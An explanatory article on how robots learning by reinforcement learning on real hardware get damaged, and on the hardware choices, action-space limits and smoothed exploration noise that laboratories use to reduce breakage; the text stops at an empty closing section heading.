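# Preventing damage when robots learn by trial and error

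## How robots learn by trial and error, and what breaks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A control engineer using it on a robot arm specifies what counts as success, and the algorithm learns the movements that the engineer would otherwise have to specify. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich and the German Aerospace Center, dates the first results on physical machines to the 1990s, with a wheeled robot and a task of fitting a peg into a hole. Neural networks widened the range of tasks in the 2010s, but they needed far more trials, and much of the field moved into simulators. When researchers train on hardware instead, some failed attempts cause physical damage.

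### An arm learning to grasp

A Google experiment called QT-Opt contains all the basic parts of learning by trial and error. Seven robot arms, each with a two-finger gripper, learned to pick up assorted objects from bins using ordinary camera images. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), some of whom took part in the experiment, describe it in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

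The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into the next command. Here it takes an image from a camera above the arm's shoulder and outputs a movement of the gripper, repeating this until the attempt, called an episode, ends. The reward is the score, which software assigns by reading the gripper's position and comparing images with and without the grasp to decide whether the arm has picked something up. A reset then returns the robot and the scene to a usable starting state for the next episode. With a bin, this can just mean opening the gripper above it and moving the arm back to its home position.

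A policy rarely drives the motors directly. Its commands go to a low-level controller, a fast and usually hand-engineered loop that turns them into motor currents. In one of Raffin's experiments, the policy issued a command 30 times a second, while the controller regulated the motor current 3,000 times a second. The controller executes harmful commands as accurately as useful ones unless an engineer builds limits into it.

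Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum doesn't include gear wear unless someone adds a penalty for it to the reward. For example, if a robot picking objects out of a bin is rewarded only for getting the object out, a grasp that scrapes its wrist along the wall earns as much as a clean one.

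Early actions are close to random because the policy has not yet learned which actions work. In QT-Opt, the policy favours the action with the highest estimated long-term reward, but before training those estimates carry no information. Even a half-trained policy needs to explore by trying actions whose results are not yet known. For robots with continuous movements, the usual method is aₜ = μ(sₜ) + εₜ, where μ(sₜ) is the action the policy would choose in state sₜ and εₜ is a random number, or one for each motor, drawn afresh from a bell curve at every step.

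The Google team avoided the worst of this phase. They wrote a simple grasping script by hand and used it for the first 200,000 attempts, of which roughly 15 to 30% succeeded. As a rule of thumb, they let the learned policy collect data only once it succeeded more than 20% of the time. The final policy succeeded 96% of the time. Still, the scripted phase alone produced roughly 140,000 or more failed grasps, on robots that had to be usable the next day.

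Newer systems include vision-language-action models (VLAs) and coding agents. A VLA is a large pretrained model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. When it practises on a real robot, it starts with behaviour learned from earlier data instead of random actions. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs, here to control robots or train their policies. Its mistakes affect the robot's movements through this code, which may send a single movement command or carry out a whole training run.

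### What breaks

Ibarz and colleagues name four hazards of exploration: repeated falls, self-collisions, jerky actuation and collisions with obstacles. Other laboratories have reported examples of each, along with some kinds of damage that develop more slowly.

The random noise described above makes commands jerky. Because each random number is independent of the last, a motor may be pushed one way and then the other a fraction of a second later. Ibarz and colleagues warn that this can damage gearboxes and actuators. Raffin had this problem with a robot's neck, a flexible column bent by four motor-driven tendons. The run had to stop early because the high-frequency commands damaged the tendons, and friction at the bearings could have snapped them. This happened even though the experiment's safety limits kept tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons and capped each change at 5. Limiting the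 size of commands evidently does little to reduce how often they reverse.

Falls can damage legged robots, but how much depends heavily on the machine. Ibarz and colleagues write that repeated falling "quickly damages the hardware" of a robot that has yet to learn to balance. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls by a lightweight two-legged robot, on surfaces that included concrete pavements and unpaved roads. Only two hardware failures occurred, which the team traced to loose screws and glue, and in most cases the robot was walking again within five seconds. But this was one robot built with impacts in mind, and it would be rash to expect the same of a heavier one.

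A robot learning by trial and error can wear itself out by repeatedly hitting its own body. The supplementary notes to *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describe experiments in which a robot tried random joint angles while learning to drop a ball into a bin, and frequently collided with itself. One collision was unlikely to break the robot, but hundreds could wear out the gearboxes, because each servo motor kept pushing for a while before it detected that it was blocked. The researchers had 210 runs to complete, so they first tried every movement in simulation and gave a poor score to those that would cause a self-collision.

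Collisions with the scene can destroy the object instead of the robot. Voigt and Haddadin spent two years training robot arms to insert connectors, plugs and keys into tight sockets. In *Models Matter* (2026), they report "repeated destruction of real components" when the learning algorithm had little built-in knowledge of contact forces. They explain that the arm pushed without the precision or direction the fit required, so failed attempts systematically damaged parts. More practice of the same kind would then break more parts, at least until the policy learned to push correctly.

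Overloading a joint at the end of its travel is better documented as a hazard than as a cause of damage. In *ROBEL*, which describes a pair of low-cost robots for learning research, Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019) count how often a policy exceeds a joint's position, speed and current limits. These counts measure exposure to the hazard but don't show whether anything broke.

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of ordinary wear, in a four-legged, 3D-printed robot built for reinforcement learning. During development, a hip cover fractured from walking, leg housings cracked as stress accumulated, and plastic gears inside a motor wore down. After a leg broke during a learning run, the team noticed a missing screw, which might have shifted the load. The knee motors on the cheaper version repeatedly gave overheating warnings. In a stress test that stalled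 the joints with a heavy weight, one motor reached its 72°C cutoff and shut down after about half an hour.

The robot also wore holes in its own feet. Each step did very little damage, and the wear showed only after long training. The feet ground fine dust from the fibreboard floor, and the dust changed the friction under them. Slow wear therefore not only damages the robot but also changes the body and the ground that the policy has learned to use. Gripper fingers wear in a similar way.

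Lupu and colleagues also shortened the random phase. The learning software they adapted takes 5,000 random steps before learning starts. They cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes on the robot, partly because random actions could damage it. Average performance on this robot stayed comparable.

### The main early record of practice

An article by Ibarz and colleagues, who worked at Google, its sister company X, Stanford and Berkeley, describes much of what laboratories do about these hazards. They review their own projects through three case studies rather than survey the field, and they say the article "naturally includes numerous opinions".

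The first case covers manipulation skills such as fitting a block into a shape-sorting cube, opening doors and stacking Lego. Many of these took only a few hours of robot time, in fairly constrained laboratory settings. The second is the QT-Opt grasping work, in which the authors learned to keep several robots running day and night with one human operator. The third is Minitaur, a small, cheap four-legged robot that learned to walk, at first in simulation and later directly on the hardware.

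The article is unusually useful because the researchers broke and repaired these systems themselves and explain their choices. It has the usual weaknesses of a first-hand account: the cases are projects that worked, the researchers judge their own methods, and the article lists hazards and remedies without counting damaged parts. It also predates vision-language-action models and coding agents. Its advice is best read as the considered judgement of an experienced group, to be checked against later measurements where these exist.

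The article uses "robot persistence" to mean a robot's capacity to keep collecting data and training with little human help, and divides it into two parts. Self-persistence is the robot's ability to avoid disabling itself, which the article defines as keeping its full range of motion while performing the task. Task persistence is the ability to keep the task repeatable, so that later attempts can start as the first one did.

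Hardware damage and loss of task persistence can occur separately. An undamaged arm has to stop if it throws its only object out of reach, while an arm with a cracked gear may keep working for hours over a well-designed bin. The two problems therefore need different remedies, such as gentler commands to protect the gears and raised bin walls to keep the objects in reach. Some tasks, such as welding metal or cutting vegetables, can't be undone, so each new attempt needs fresh material. In 2020 the authors considered task persistence mostly an open problem.

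A small experiment shows how much human help the second kind of failure can require. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) had a hobby-grade arm move a cube into a tray and back, so that each task reset the other. Under one of their two scheduling rules, a person spent 10.4 seconds helping for every successful attempt. Of that, 7.1 seconds went on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which left it undamaged but with nothing to work on.

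### How good the evidence is

Researchers agree that robots break during learning. *A Survey of Behavior Learning Applications in Robotics* (2019) lists wear, breakage and repairs among the reasons so much machine learning is limited to perception or simulation. But we can infer little from this agreement about how often robots break or how much damage each precaution prevents. Most of the cases above come from a sentence, a caption or a supplementary note in a paper about something else.

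The published record probably understates the damage considerably. In Raffin's comparison of controllers for the robot neck, the entries for ordinary random noise read "N/A" because the run that damaged the tendons never produced a policy to measure. Raffin explains the gap, but a laboratory that strips a gearbox, replaces it and then gets a good result has little reason to mention the gearbox.

Few controlled comparisons exist, and they tend to measure something related to damage rather than damage itself. Voigt and Haddadin ran an unusually large one, with 22 insertion tasks on 22 arms, and varied how much physical knowledge they built into the learner. Average success rose from 5.7% at the lowest level they tested to 100% with their own fully structured method, which assumes that the robot knows where the socket is. They measured success rate and reported broken components as a supporting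 observation.

*SEVI* (2026) comes closer to the question by counting unsafe events throughout training on a real robot that is learning to insert a USB plug. Over three three-hour runs per method, *SEVI* had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than SQRL, an earlier method that also learns to predict danger. Repeating whole training runs on hardware is rare, and it makes the result more believable than a single run would. But the experiment still covers only one task and three runs per method, and an unsafe event means that the robot crossed a limit the experimenters set, which may or may not have damaged it.

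Other tallies mix damage with ordinary failure. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a paper on robots for industrial work, logs a human intervention whenever a robot hits its surroundings, itself or its other arm, and also when it gets stuck repeating a motion or the scene is too disordered to continue. The total is a fair measure of how often a person has to step in, but it doesn't give a good idea of how much the robot strains its parts.

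Actual counts of broken parts are scarce enough that the one in *ROBEL* deserves a close look. Ahn and colleagues report figures from two sites:

| Site | Training hours | Motors bought | Motors broken | Hours per broken motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 150 | 19 | about 470 |
| B | 5,000 | 40 | 10 | 500 |

The last column is calculated from the others, and its values for the two sites are close. The share of purchased motors that broke differs more, at 13% for site A and 25% for site B, but site B also had about twice as many training hours per motor bought. Comparing the robots by share of motors broken would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which laboratory treats its machines more roughly. The figures cover low-cost robots designed to survive this kind of use, so they are no guide to an industrial arm or a humanoid.

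Telrandhe and Sharma give the most systematic account of the time, human help and wear that practice requires. Their software records the first two directly for every attempt and uses total joint movement as a proxy for wear. One success took about 7,700 degrees of movement, summed over all joints, under one scheduling rule and 8,300 under the other. The data come from 51 minutes of robot time over five sessions, with policies that were no longer learning, so they describe repeated practice more than the erratic early phase. They have not yet related joint movement to motor current or temperature, so a slow sweep through the air and a hard shove against the table count the same if the joints turn equally far.

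## Choosing hardware that survives mistakes

A laboratory's choice of robot largely determines how much damage a bad command does. Motors and gearboxes matter most because they take the load when a moving joint suddenly stops.

### Why gears break on impact

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so engineers usually put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. With a 100:1 gearbox, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the joint gets roughly 100 times the motor's torque, minus friction. This lets a cheap, compact motor lift a useful load.

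The same gearbox makes the joint hard for an outside force to move. If the joint turns at speed ω and the gear ratio is N, the motor's rotor (its spinning part) turns at Nω. A rotor with inertia J then has kinetic energy ½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω². At the joint, the rotor therefore behaves as if its inertia were N²J, which is called its reflected inertia. Because the ratio is squared, a rotor geared at 100:1 has 100 times the reflected inertia of the same rotor at 10:1.

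Suppose a robot finger with an inertia of 0.001 kg·m² swings at 5 radians per second, hits a table and stops within a hundredth of a second. Its motor's rotor has an inertia of 0.000005 kg·m². With a 10:1 gear ratio, the rotor's reflected inertia is 0.0005 kg·m², half the finger's own, and stopping the rotor puts a load of 0.25 newton-metres on the gears. At 100:1, the reflected inertia is 0.05 kg·m², fifty times the finger's own, and the load is 25 newton-metres. These numbers are only illustrative, and real parts flex, which spreads the impact over a longer time. Even so, the rotor accounts for almost all the inertia in the highly geared finger, and the gear teeth have to stop it.

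A joint with a low gear ratio is backdrivable, meaning that a push on the finger turns the motor backwards and the joint gives way. This tendency to yield on contact is called compliance, and it can come from the mechanics, as here, or from the controller's software. Because low-ratio gears have little friction, the motor current is a fair measure of the force at the fingertip.

Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered actuators of this kind in the Cheetah series of robots, credits them with making learned walking possible. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Kim recalls that people had tried reinforcement learning before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when a policy makes a mistake. Learning then solved much of the walking problem, Kim says, "but the hardware was the enabler". Kim is not a neutral judge of these motors,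 and this is a recollection rather than an experiment. The physics supports Kim's account, but robots with highly geared motors have also learned on physical hardware, so low gear ratios can't be the only answer.

*EyeSight Hand* (2024) makes a similar argument about robot hands. Many hands have a motor at each joint, which has to be small, so designers gear it heavily. These motors tend to overheat under continuous load, and their reflected inertia raises the risk of breakage.

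Springs can also protect the gears. The German Aerospace Center's Awiwi hand has an elastic drive that survived a blow from a 500-gram hammer, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The hand's fingers moved more than five times as fast as the motors alone could move them. Its designer argued that such a hand could learn by trial and error without costly damage.

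### Robots built for learning

*TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that costs about $5,000 and relies on a low gear ratio of 9:1. Its three fingers, each with three joints, reach down to a table to handle objects. The fingertips are soft, and each finger can yield to a push from any direction. The researchers compare it with D'Claw, the three-fingered hand in *ROBEL*, whose motors have a ratio of 212.6:1. Reflected inertia scales with the square of the gear ratio, so if the rotors were identical, D'Claw's would be about 560 times as high. The rotors differ, so the actual gap may be larger or smaller.

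Wüthrich and colleagues tested wear without impacts by running one finger through a fast, repetitive motion in free air until something broke. A timing belt failed after 79 days. In a second test, the printed shell of the middle link broke after 72 days, and the team has since improved the design. In a shorter test more relevant to learning, two robots of a closely related version moved at random for a week, hitting their own fingers and other objects, and nothing broke. The researchers caution that these results are not statistically significant.

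The institute that built the robots let outsiders use them in its Real Robot Challenge, where entrants submitted programs remotely and downloaded the recorded data. One team of entrants wrote in *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (2021) that the robots' robust design and several safety measures made even random commands acceptable.

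Ahn and colleagues instead accept high gear ratios and make the motors easy to replace. Their D'Claw robot has nine motors and costs $3,500, and their four-legged robot, D'Kitty, has twelve and costs $4,200. Each motor comes as a unit with its own gears and controller, and a person can build a D'Claw in about four hours. D'Kitty is symmetrical and can walk upside down, so a run can continue after it lands on its back.

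Over *ROBEL*'s 14,000 hours of training, the motor failures counted earlier average about one for every three weeks of continuous operation. Screws also came loose, which the team blames on vibration from repeated collisions. The counts include the development period, and Ahn and colleagues say the finished design is much more reliable.

The Open Ant also uses highly geared motors, but its designers chose ones that are large for the robot's size. Lupu and colleagues calculate that when the 1.2 kg robot stands on two legs at 45 degrees, each knee has to hold about 0.66 newton-metres, modestly below the motor's nominal torque of 0.82. On the cheaper version, each knee needs 0.54 newton-metres from a motor with a nominal torque of 0.28, which explains the overheating described earlier. Parts for the cheaper version cost about $500 instead of $2,200.

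The Open Ant's shape and joint limits also prevent it from hitting itself, even under random commands. Lupu and colleagues warn that protecting a more complex robot could take substantially more effort.

There is much less evidence of the Open Ant's endurance than of *ROBEL*'s, because its published learning runs total only 20 hours across both versions. But the team documented its repairs unusually well. They covered the worn feet with rubbery printed "socks" and added ribs inside the leg shells. Within ten minutes, they fixed the leg that had broken during a learning run and carried on. The hardest fault to find left no visible damage. The robot kept briefly losing contact with its motors, and an oscilloscope showed that the supply voltage dipped each time. The team suspected vibration was shaking the power plug loose, and wiring the supply directly to the board fixed the problem.

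DEX-EE, a robot hand made by the British company Shadow Robot with Google DeepMind, has the same goal but costs much more. DeepMind had bought Shadow Robot's earlier Dexterous Hand in 2017. According to Shadow Robot's *Collaborative Working*, the company had not designed that hand for repeated impacts, and DeepMind's learning protocols "proved too challenging". The replacement took five years. Engineers began with a single finger and tested each component before building the complete hand.

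In each of DEX-EE's three fingers, five motors pull on tendons to move four joints. RoboticsTomorrow's *The most sensitive and durable robot hand yet created* (2025) explains that this arrangement removes backlash, the free play when a joint changes direction. Shadow Robot says a force controller running 10,000 times a second makes every joint yield on contact. If a finger breaks, users can quickly replace it as a module, according to The Robot Report's *DEX-EE hand helps Google DeepMind advance robotic manipulation*.

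RoboticsTomorrow reports more than 1,000 hours of testing, which included random movements like those of an untrained policy and blows from pistons and tools. DeepMind has also shown the hand plugging in a connector inside an enclosure so tight that the fingers keep hitting the walls. These results are encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from the manufacturer or from trade press relying on its account. The product page, Shadow Robot's *Introducing DEX-EE Series Robots*, advertises a "long mean time to failure" without giving a figure or listing the parts that wore out. Google DeepMind (2024) describes using the hand to test a method that transfers skills from simulation and reduces physical practice, which is a gentler use than DeepMind originally specified.

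### What broke in OpenAI's robot hand

DEX-EE had to improve on the earlier Shadow hand, which OpenAI used in its experiments. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) taught that hand to turn a block to a requested position. Twenty motors in the hand's base pull 40 tendons to move 24 joints. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, with randomly varied physics, so the real hand never went through the erratic early phase of learning.

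It still broke often enough for the researchers to call hardware breakage "one of the key challenges" of the work. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down failed most often, probably because it carries the largest load. The team then trained a policy with that joint locked. Over ten trials, its median number of successful turns in a row was 28.5, against 13 for the policy that could use the joint. Ten trials is a small sample, but locking the most fragile joint seems to have helped on this task.

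Repairs also made the results harder to compare. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that fixing the hand often changed some aspect of its behavior, and they had to collect their main results at different times because of breakages. A policy tested after a repair was in effect running on a slightly different robot. For one set of comparisons, they alternated trials of different policies on the same hand so that any change would affect all the policies.

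A year later, OpenAI used an improved version of the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wider pulley at the wrist reduced the stress on its tendon, which then lasted more than three times as long. Better tensioners made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times as long. The team also moved sensor cables inside the fingers to reduce wear, and manually set each motor's maximum torque to the lowest level at which the hand could still reach its commanded positions. The paper gives the gains in tendon life as multiples, not hours, so we can't tell how long a tendon lasted or compare the hand with *ROBEL*.

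OpenAI's improvements suggest that the load on a tendon and the parts it runs over matter at least as much to wear as the choice of tendons itself. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes the Shadow hand's susceptibility to wear to its opposed pairs of tendons, but DEX-EE and *ORCA* (2025) use tendons too. ORCA, a low-cost hand, ran for over seven hours without repair before its makers ended the test. That is too short to show much about long-term wear, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's improvements.

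### Cheap robots and robust ones

*LEAP Hand* (2023) reports that tendon-driven hands like Shadow's cost over $100,000 and often need significant maintenance. That much money would buy 28 D'Claws. Even if a D'Claw's nine motors accounted for its whole price, each would cost less than $390, so at *ROBEL*'s rate of breakage, replacement motors cost less than a dollar per hour of training. The labour of replacing them is extra, but a laboratory can budget for this and keep spare motors.

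Low-cost hardware can also be durable. *All the Feels* (2022) reports that D'Manus, a 3D-printable hand, operated for over 10,000 hours across three locations in a year with five breakages, or about one per 2,000 hours. Those hours of operation may be easier on a hand than *ROBEL*'s hours of training.

Repair time can matter more than the price of the part. *DeXtreme* (2022) ran most of its trials on an Allegro Hand, a commercial model that costs about 15,000 Swiss francs, while a wire in the hand's thumb was loose. Official repairs took so long that the team kept patching the hand themselves. To their surprise, the policies still performed well. This fits Ahn and colleagues' argument that learned policies tolerate imprecise hardware better than traditional control does, so a laboratory may not need to pay for industrial precision.

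Some designers assume that parts will fail and plan for it. *RBO Hand 3* (2022) describes a soft hand that moves by air pressure. It estimates that the fingers last at least 300 hours of continuous use but the pouch-shaped actuators only 60, so the designers made the hand very easy to repair. A sacrificial part takes damage that would otherwise reach something more expensive. The Open Ant's socks, for example, wear out in place of its feet.

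A spare robot is useful only if the policy still works on it. Ahn and colleagues tested this by running policies on D'Claws they had not been trained on, including copies that another group, 60 miles away, had built from the written instructions. The policies reproduced the desired behaviour. Few other groups report such a test, although without one they can't know whether replacing a broken robot will take an afternoon or require a new round of training.

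Durable hardware is usually weaker, slower or larger. To grip with the same force, a motor geared at 10:1 has to produce ten times the torque it would need at 100:1, so it draws more current and produces more heat. TriFinger can handle objects of only a few hundred grams. DEX-EE can pinch with a force of 10 newtons, but it is about 50% larger than a human hand. Some hands with rigid linkages withstand large forces but move too slowly for dynamic tasks, according to *EyeSight Hand*.

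For light tasks with an untrained policy, the evidence favours a cheap robot with plenty of spares. A more expensive robot makes sense when the task needs its strength or sense of touch, but a buyer should ask for its failure counts before choosing it.

A tough robot can still damage whatever it hits. Backdrivable joints protect both the robot and the object because their lower inertia reduces the force of a collision, while an oversized, highly geared motor may survive a collision that breaks the object. A tough robot can also overheat. Wüthrich and colleagues let TriFinger's fingers collide freely, but their software still caps the current to each motor.

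## Restricting and smoothing the commands a policy can give

Engineers can also prevent some damage by restricting the policy to a safe action space, a set of commands chosen so that none of them should cause damage. The policy can explore freely within this set, even at random. But commands that are harmless individually can still wear out a gearbox if they keep reversing, so laboratories also smooth the commands over time.

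### Building a safe action space

An engineer first decides whether the policy will command joint torques, target joint angles, or hand positions. A torque limit directly caps how hard the motor drives a joint, but a joint under constant torque keeps accelerating until something stops it. If the policy commands angles, the low-level controller stops each joint at its target, although it usually pushes harder and harder when an obstacle is in the way. Commanding hand positions lets the engineer describe tables and walls in room coordinates. The controller then has to work out the joint angles, and in some arm poses a small hand movement requires a very fast joint movement.

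The best choice depends on what is likely to break. For a robot neck like the one whose tendons were damaged in the earlier experiment, Raffin suggests commanding tendon forces within fixed bounds instead of motor positions, which directly limits the load on the tendons. Policies for arms that handle objects often command small hand movements instead. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such commands on two different arms that learned to insert plugs, hang up objects and open a drawer.

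The engineer then bounds the workspace, typically with a virtual box that the hand may not leave. Capping the size of each step also limits speed. For example, if the policy sends ten commands a second and each moves the hand at most 1 cm, the hand can average no more than 10 cm per second. The joints need their own speed caps because of the awkward arm poses mentioned above.

Limiting the hand to a box-shaped region doesn't stop the elbow from hitting something, so the software also uses a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings to calculate where the whole arm would go. It rejects any command that would make the arm hit a wall or another part of the robot, or turn a joint beyond its range.

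Badly scaled limits can make the robot shake. Many learning algorithms begin by drawing commands from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In an example from Raffin, the allowed commands run only from −0.02 to 0.02. About 98% of the early draws would fall outside this range, and software usually clips these to the nearest limit. The robot would then jump from one limit to the other at about half the steps. Raffin therefore recommends that the policy always work with numbers between −1 and 1, which software converts into physical units.

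### How QT-Opt discards unsafe commands

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google grasping system that builds these checks into a learning algorithm. Each command can move the gripper in three dimensions, turn it about the vertical axis, open or close it, or end the attempt. The gripper always approaches from above, which already rules out many awkward poses.

To choose a command, the program draws 64 candidates and a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each. The program fits a bell curve to the best six, draws 64 more candidates from that curve and repeats the selection. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the program rejects unsafe candidates during this process, including any that would move the arm outside the volume above the bin or break its geometric or kinematic limits (how its joints can move). The same approach can limit the arm's speed.

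This algorithm can easily reject a command because it already compares many candidates. When a policy outputs only one command, its software has to clip or correct that command, for example with a control barrier function, a mathematical condition that keeps the robot away from unsafe states. The software still has to check commands after the policy has learned to grasp, because the policy continues to explore. In QT-Opt's later data collection, one command in five was random.

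The geometric checks can't cover anything missing from the model, such as the loose objects in the bin. The robot has to touch these objects to do its job, so contact with them can't be banned. Ibarz and colleagues suggest adding a force-torque sensor at the wrist that stops the arm on impact.

The workspace limits also made some grasps impossible. Small round objects sometimes rolled into the corners of the bin, where Kalashnikov and colleagues' hard bounds kept the gripper from reaching them, and no amount of training could have fixed this. When a robot had to empty a bin of 28 objects without replacement, it succeeded on 88% of its first 20 attempts but on only 76% of all 30. A small black lock stuck in a corner caused many of the failures. Still, the same policy succeeded on 96% of grasps when objects went back into the bin, so the protection was probably worth the lost grasps.

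Raffin describes the same drawback in a racing car. Restricting its steering range speeds up learning because there are fewer commands to try, but the car can then never take sharp turns at full speed. Ibarz and colleagues warn that overly strict constraints can also slow learning by limiting exploration. Both effects are plausible, since removing useless commands saves trials, but removing useful ones may leave only a roundabout way to succeed, or none.

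### Why random commands wear out gears

Gears need a little free play between their teeth, called backlash, to turn smoothly. When the motor's torque changes direction, the teeth lose contact, cross the gap and strike each other on the other side. A policy that adds independent random noise to each command reverses its commands many times a second, so the teeth keep colliding even when nothing touches the robot.

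*Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions* (Meijdam, 2013) analyses this process in Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. With a preprogrammed controller, Leo could walk for more than eight hours without a failure. It averaged half an hour between failures while improving an existing policy, and five minutes while learning from scratch. Foam pads softened its falls, so Meijdam assumed that most of the gear damage came from torque reversals. This is inferred from the contrast between preprogrammed and learned walking, but the mechanics make it credible.

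When a torque T drives a motor with reflected inertia I across a gap of angle b, the teeth meet at a relative speed of √(2Tb/I). Doubling the torque raises this speed by about 41%, and every reversal produces another impact. Engineers can therefore reduce wear by making reversals rarer or lowering the torque at which they happen.

Correlated noise makes them rarer. Instead of drawing a fresh random number at every step, the program carries over most of the last one:

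εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · s · zₜ

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, zₜ is a fresh draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive samples. The square root keeps the overall spread at s for any ρ. The difference between consecutive samples has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41s for independent noise (ρ = 0) and 0.32s for ρ = 0.95, which is 78% smaller, although the noise still covers the same range of commands.

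The noise also changes sign less often. The chance of a sign change between two consecutive samples is arccos(ρ)/π, which is 50% for independent noise and about 10% at a correlation of 0.95. At 30 commands a second, that means about 3 reversals a second instead of 15. (This assumes that the policy's own command is near zero, since noise added to a large steady torque may never reverse it.)

Smoother noise can also improve exploration. A robot responds sluggishly to rapid commands, so independent pushes largely cancel out. When noise is averaged over one second at 30 commands a second, its standard deviation falls to 0.18 times that of a single command's noise if the noise is independent, but only to 0.80 times if successive commands have a noise correlation of 0.95. The correlated noise therefore moves the robot further from its usual path, which helps it discover new behaviour but may also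 make it hit a wall or lose its balance.

### Ways to smooth exploration

A low-pass filter smooths the whole command, including the policy's own contribution, by letting slow changes through and damping fast ones. It also delays the robot's response and makes the next movement depend on earlier commands, which may not be in the policy's input. Engineers can add recent commands to that input, but the policy then has more to learn. In Meijdam's pendulum simulations, neither of the two methods that added such information learned as quickly as the standard algorithm.

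Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever consecutive commands differ sharply. This teaches the policy to move smoothly, but only after the robot has carried out the jerky commands. The penalty also needs tuning, because if it is too large, the policy may learn to barely move.

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, instead make the noise depend on the robot's state. Their method, generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE), draws random weights and combines them with the policy network's internal features to calculate an offset to the command. The same state produces the same offset until the program redraws the weights, so the exploratory command tends to change gradually as the robot's state does. Redrawing at every step brings back the jerkiness of ordinary noise, and redrawing only once per episode can leave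 too little variety in a long episode.

To compare methods, Raffin and colleagues measured the continuity cost, which is the squared change between consecutive commands as a share of the largest possible change, averaged over training. They treat it as a proxy for wear. They ran each method ten times on each of four simulated walking and running tasks, with a million steps per run. The table below gives the average changes relative to independent noise, calculated from the published results. The row for redrawing every 2 steps comes from Raffin's 2025 thesis, which extends the comparison.

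| Exploration method | Change in final score | Change in continuity cost |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | −17% | −52% |
| Time-correlated noise | −10% | −45% |
| gSDE, redrawn every 2 steps | +1% | −17% |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | +3% | −26% |
| gSDE, redrawn every 64 steps | 0% | −35% |
| gSDE, redrawn every episode | −4% | −43% |

The smoothest settings lowered the score, but jerkiness could be reduced substantially with little or no loss in performance. Small differences in score mean little here because the results varied across tasks and runs. More surprisingly, removing the noise altogether only halved the continuity cost. The rest came from changes in the policy's own commands, so even perfectly smooth noise would leave much of that cost in place. The 78% reduction calculated above applies only to the noise and is not a forecast of gear wear.

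After independent noise had damaged the robot neck's tendons, Raffin and colleagues trained one policy on the neck with a low-pass filter that damped changes faster than two cycles a second, and another with gSDE. Both trained for two hours and followed a test path about equally accurately. The continuity cost, measured here as the average change per step without squaring, was 0.38 degrees for the filtered policy, 0.20 for gSDE and 0.16 for a conventional controller based on a physical model. The filter made training possible but left a jerkier policy than gSDE did, at least in this one comparison.

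A small four-legged robot also learned with gSDE over about eight hours of practice, and a radio-controlled car learned in under half an hour, both without a simulator or filter. The four-legged robot's motors have a gear ratio of 325:1, so heavily geared machines can withstand hours of learning if the commands are gentle enough. But neither robot was trained with ordinary noise for comparison, so these runs don't show how much gSDE helped.

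### When gentler commands cause more falls

Smoothing can also prevent a robot from reacting in time. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (2017), Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues compared nine exploration methods on a simulated Leo robot by counting falls and estimating gear fatigue. They based the fatigue estimate on the torque at each reversal and the number of such stresses the gear's metal can withstand. They used a simulation because the experiment would have continually damaged the real robot.

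One method, which Meijdam had also tested, restricts each command to the previous one or its immediate neighbours. Leo's motor voltage has seven levels, from −10.7 to 10.7 volts, so going from one extreme to the other takes six steps, or about a fifth of a second. The restriction drastically reduced gear fatigue, but Leo fell about 2.5 times as often as with a policy that always took the action with the highest estimated value. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that catching a fall may require a sudden reversal, which the restriction rules out. Letting the voltage move by two levels at a time reduced the falls but increased the fatigue.

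Time-correlated noise added at every step produced the best walking but also the most falls, about eight times as many as when the robot always took the best-rated action. The chosen settings may explain much of this. The noise had a correlation of 0.999 between steps, so a random push would take about half a minute to fade. At full strength, its standard deviation would be nearly 5 volts, almost half the motor's maximum of 10.7. A walking robot could hardly keep its balance against such a persistent push, and a lower correlation might have caused fewer falls.

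Combining the voltage restriction with correlated noise kept gear fatigue very low and the number of falls close to the lowest of any method, a much better result than the number of falls with either method alone would suggest. However, the robot walked less well than with correlated noise alone. Based on this experiment, a robot with fragile gears that falls safely should restrict changes in its commands, while one that breaks when it falls needs to keep its quick reactions.

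### Starting from a motion that already works

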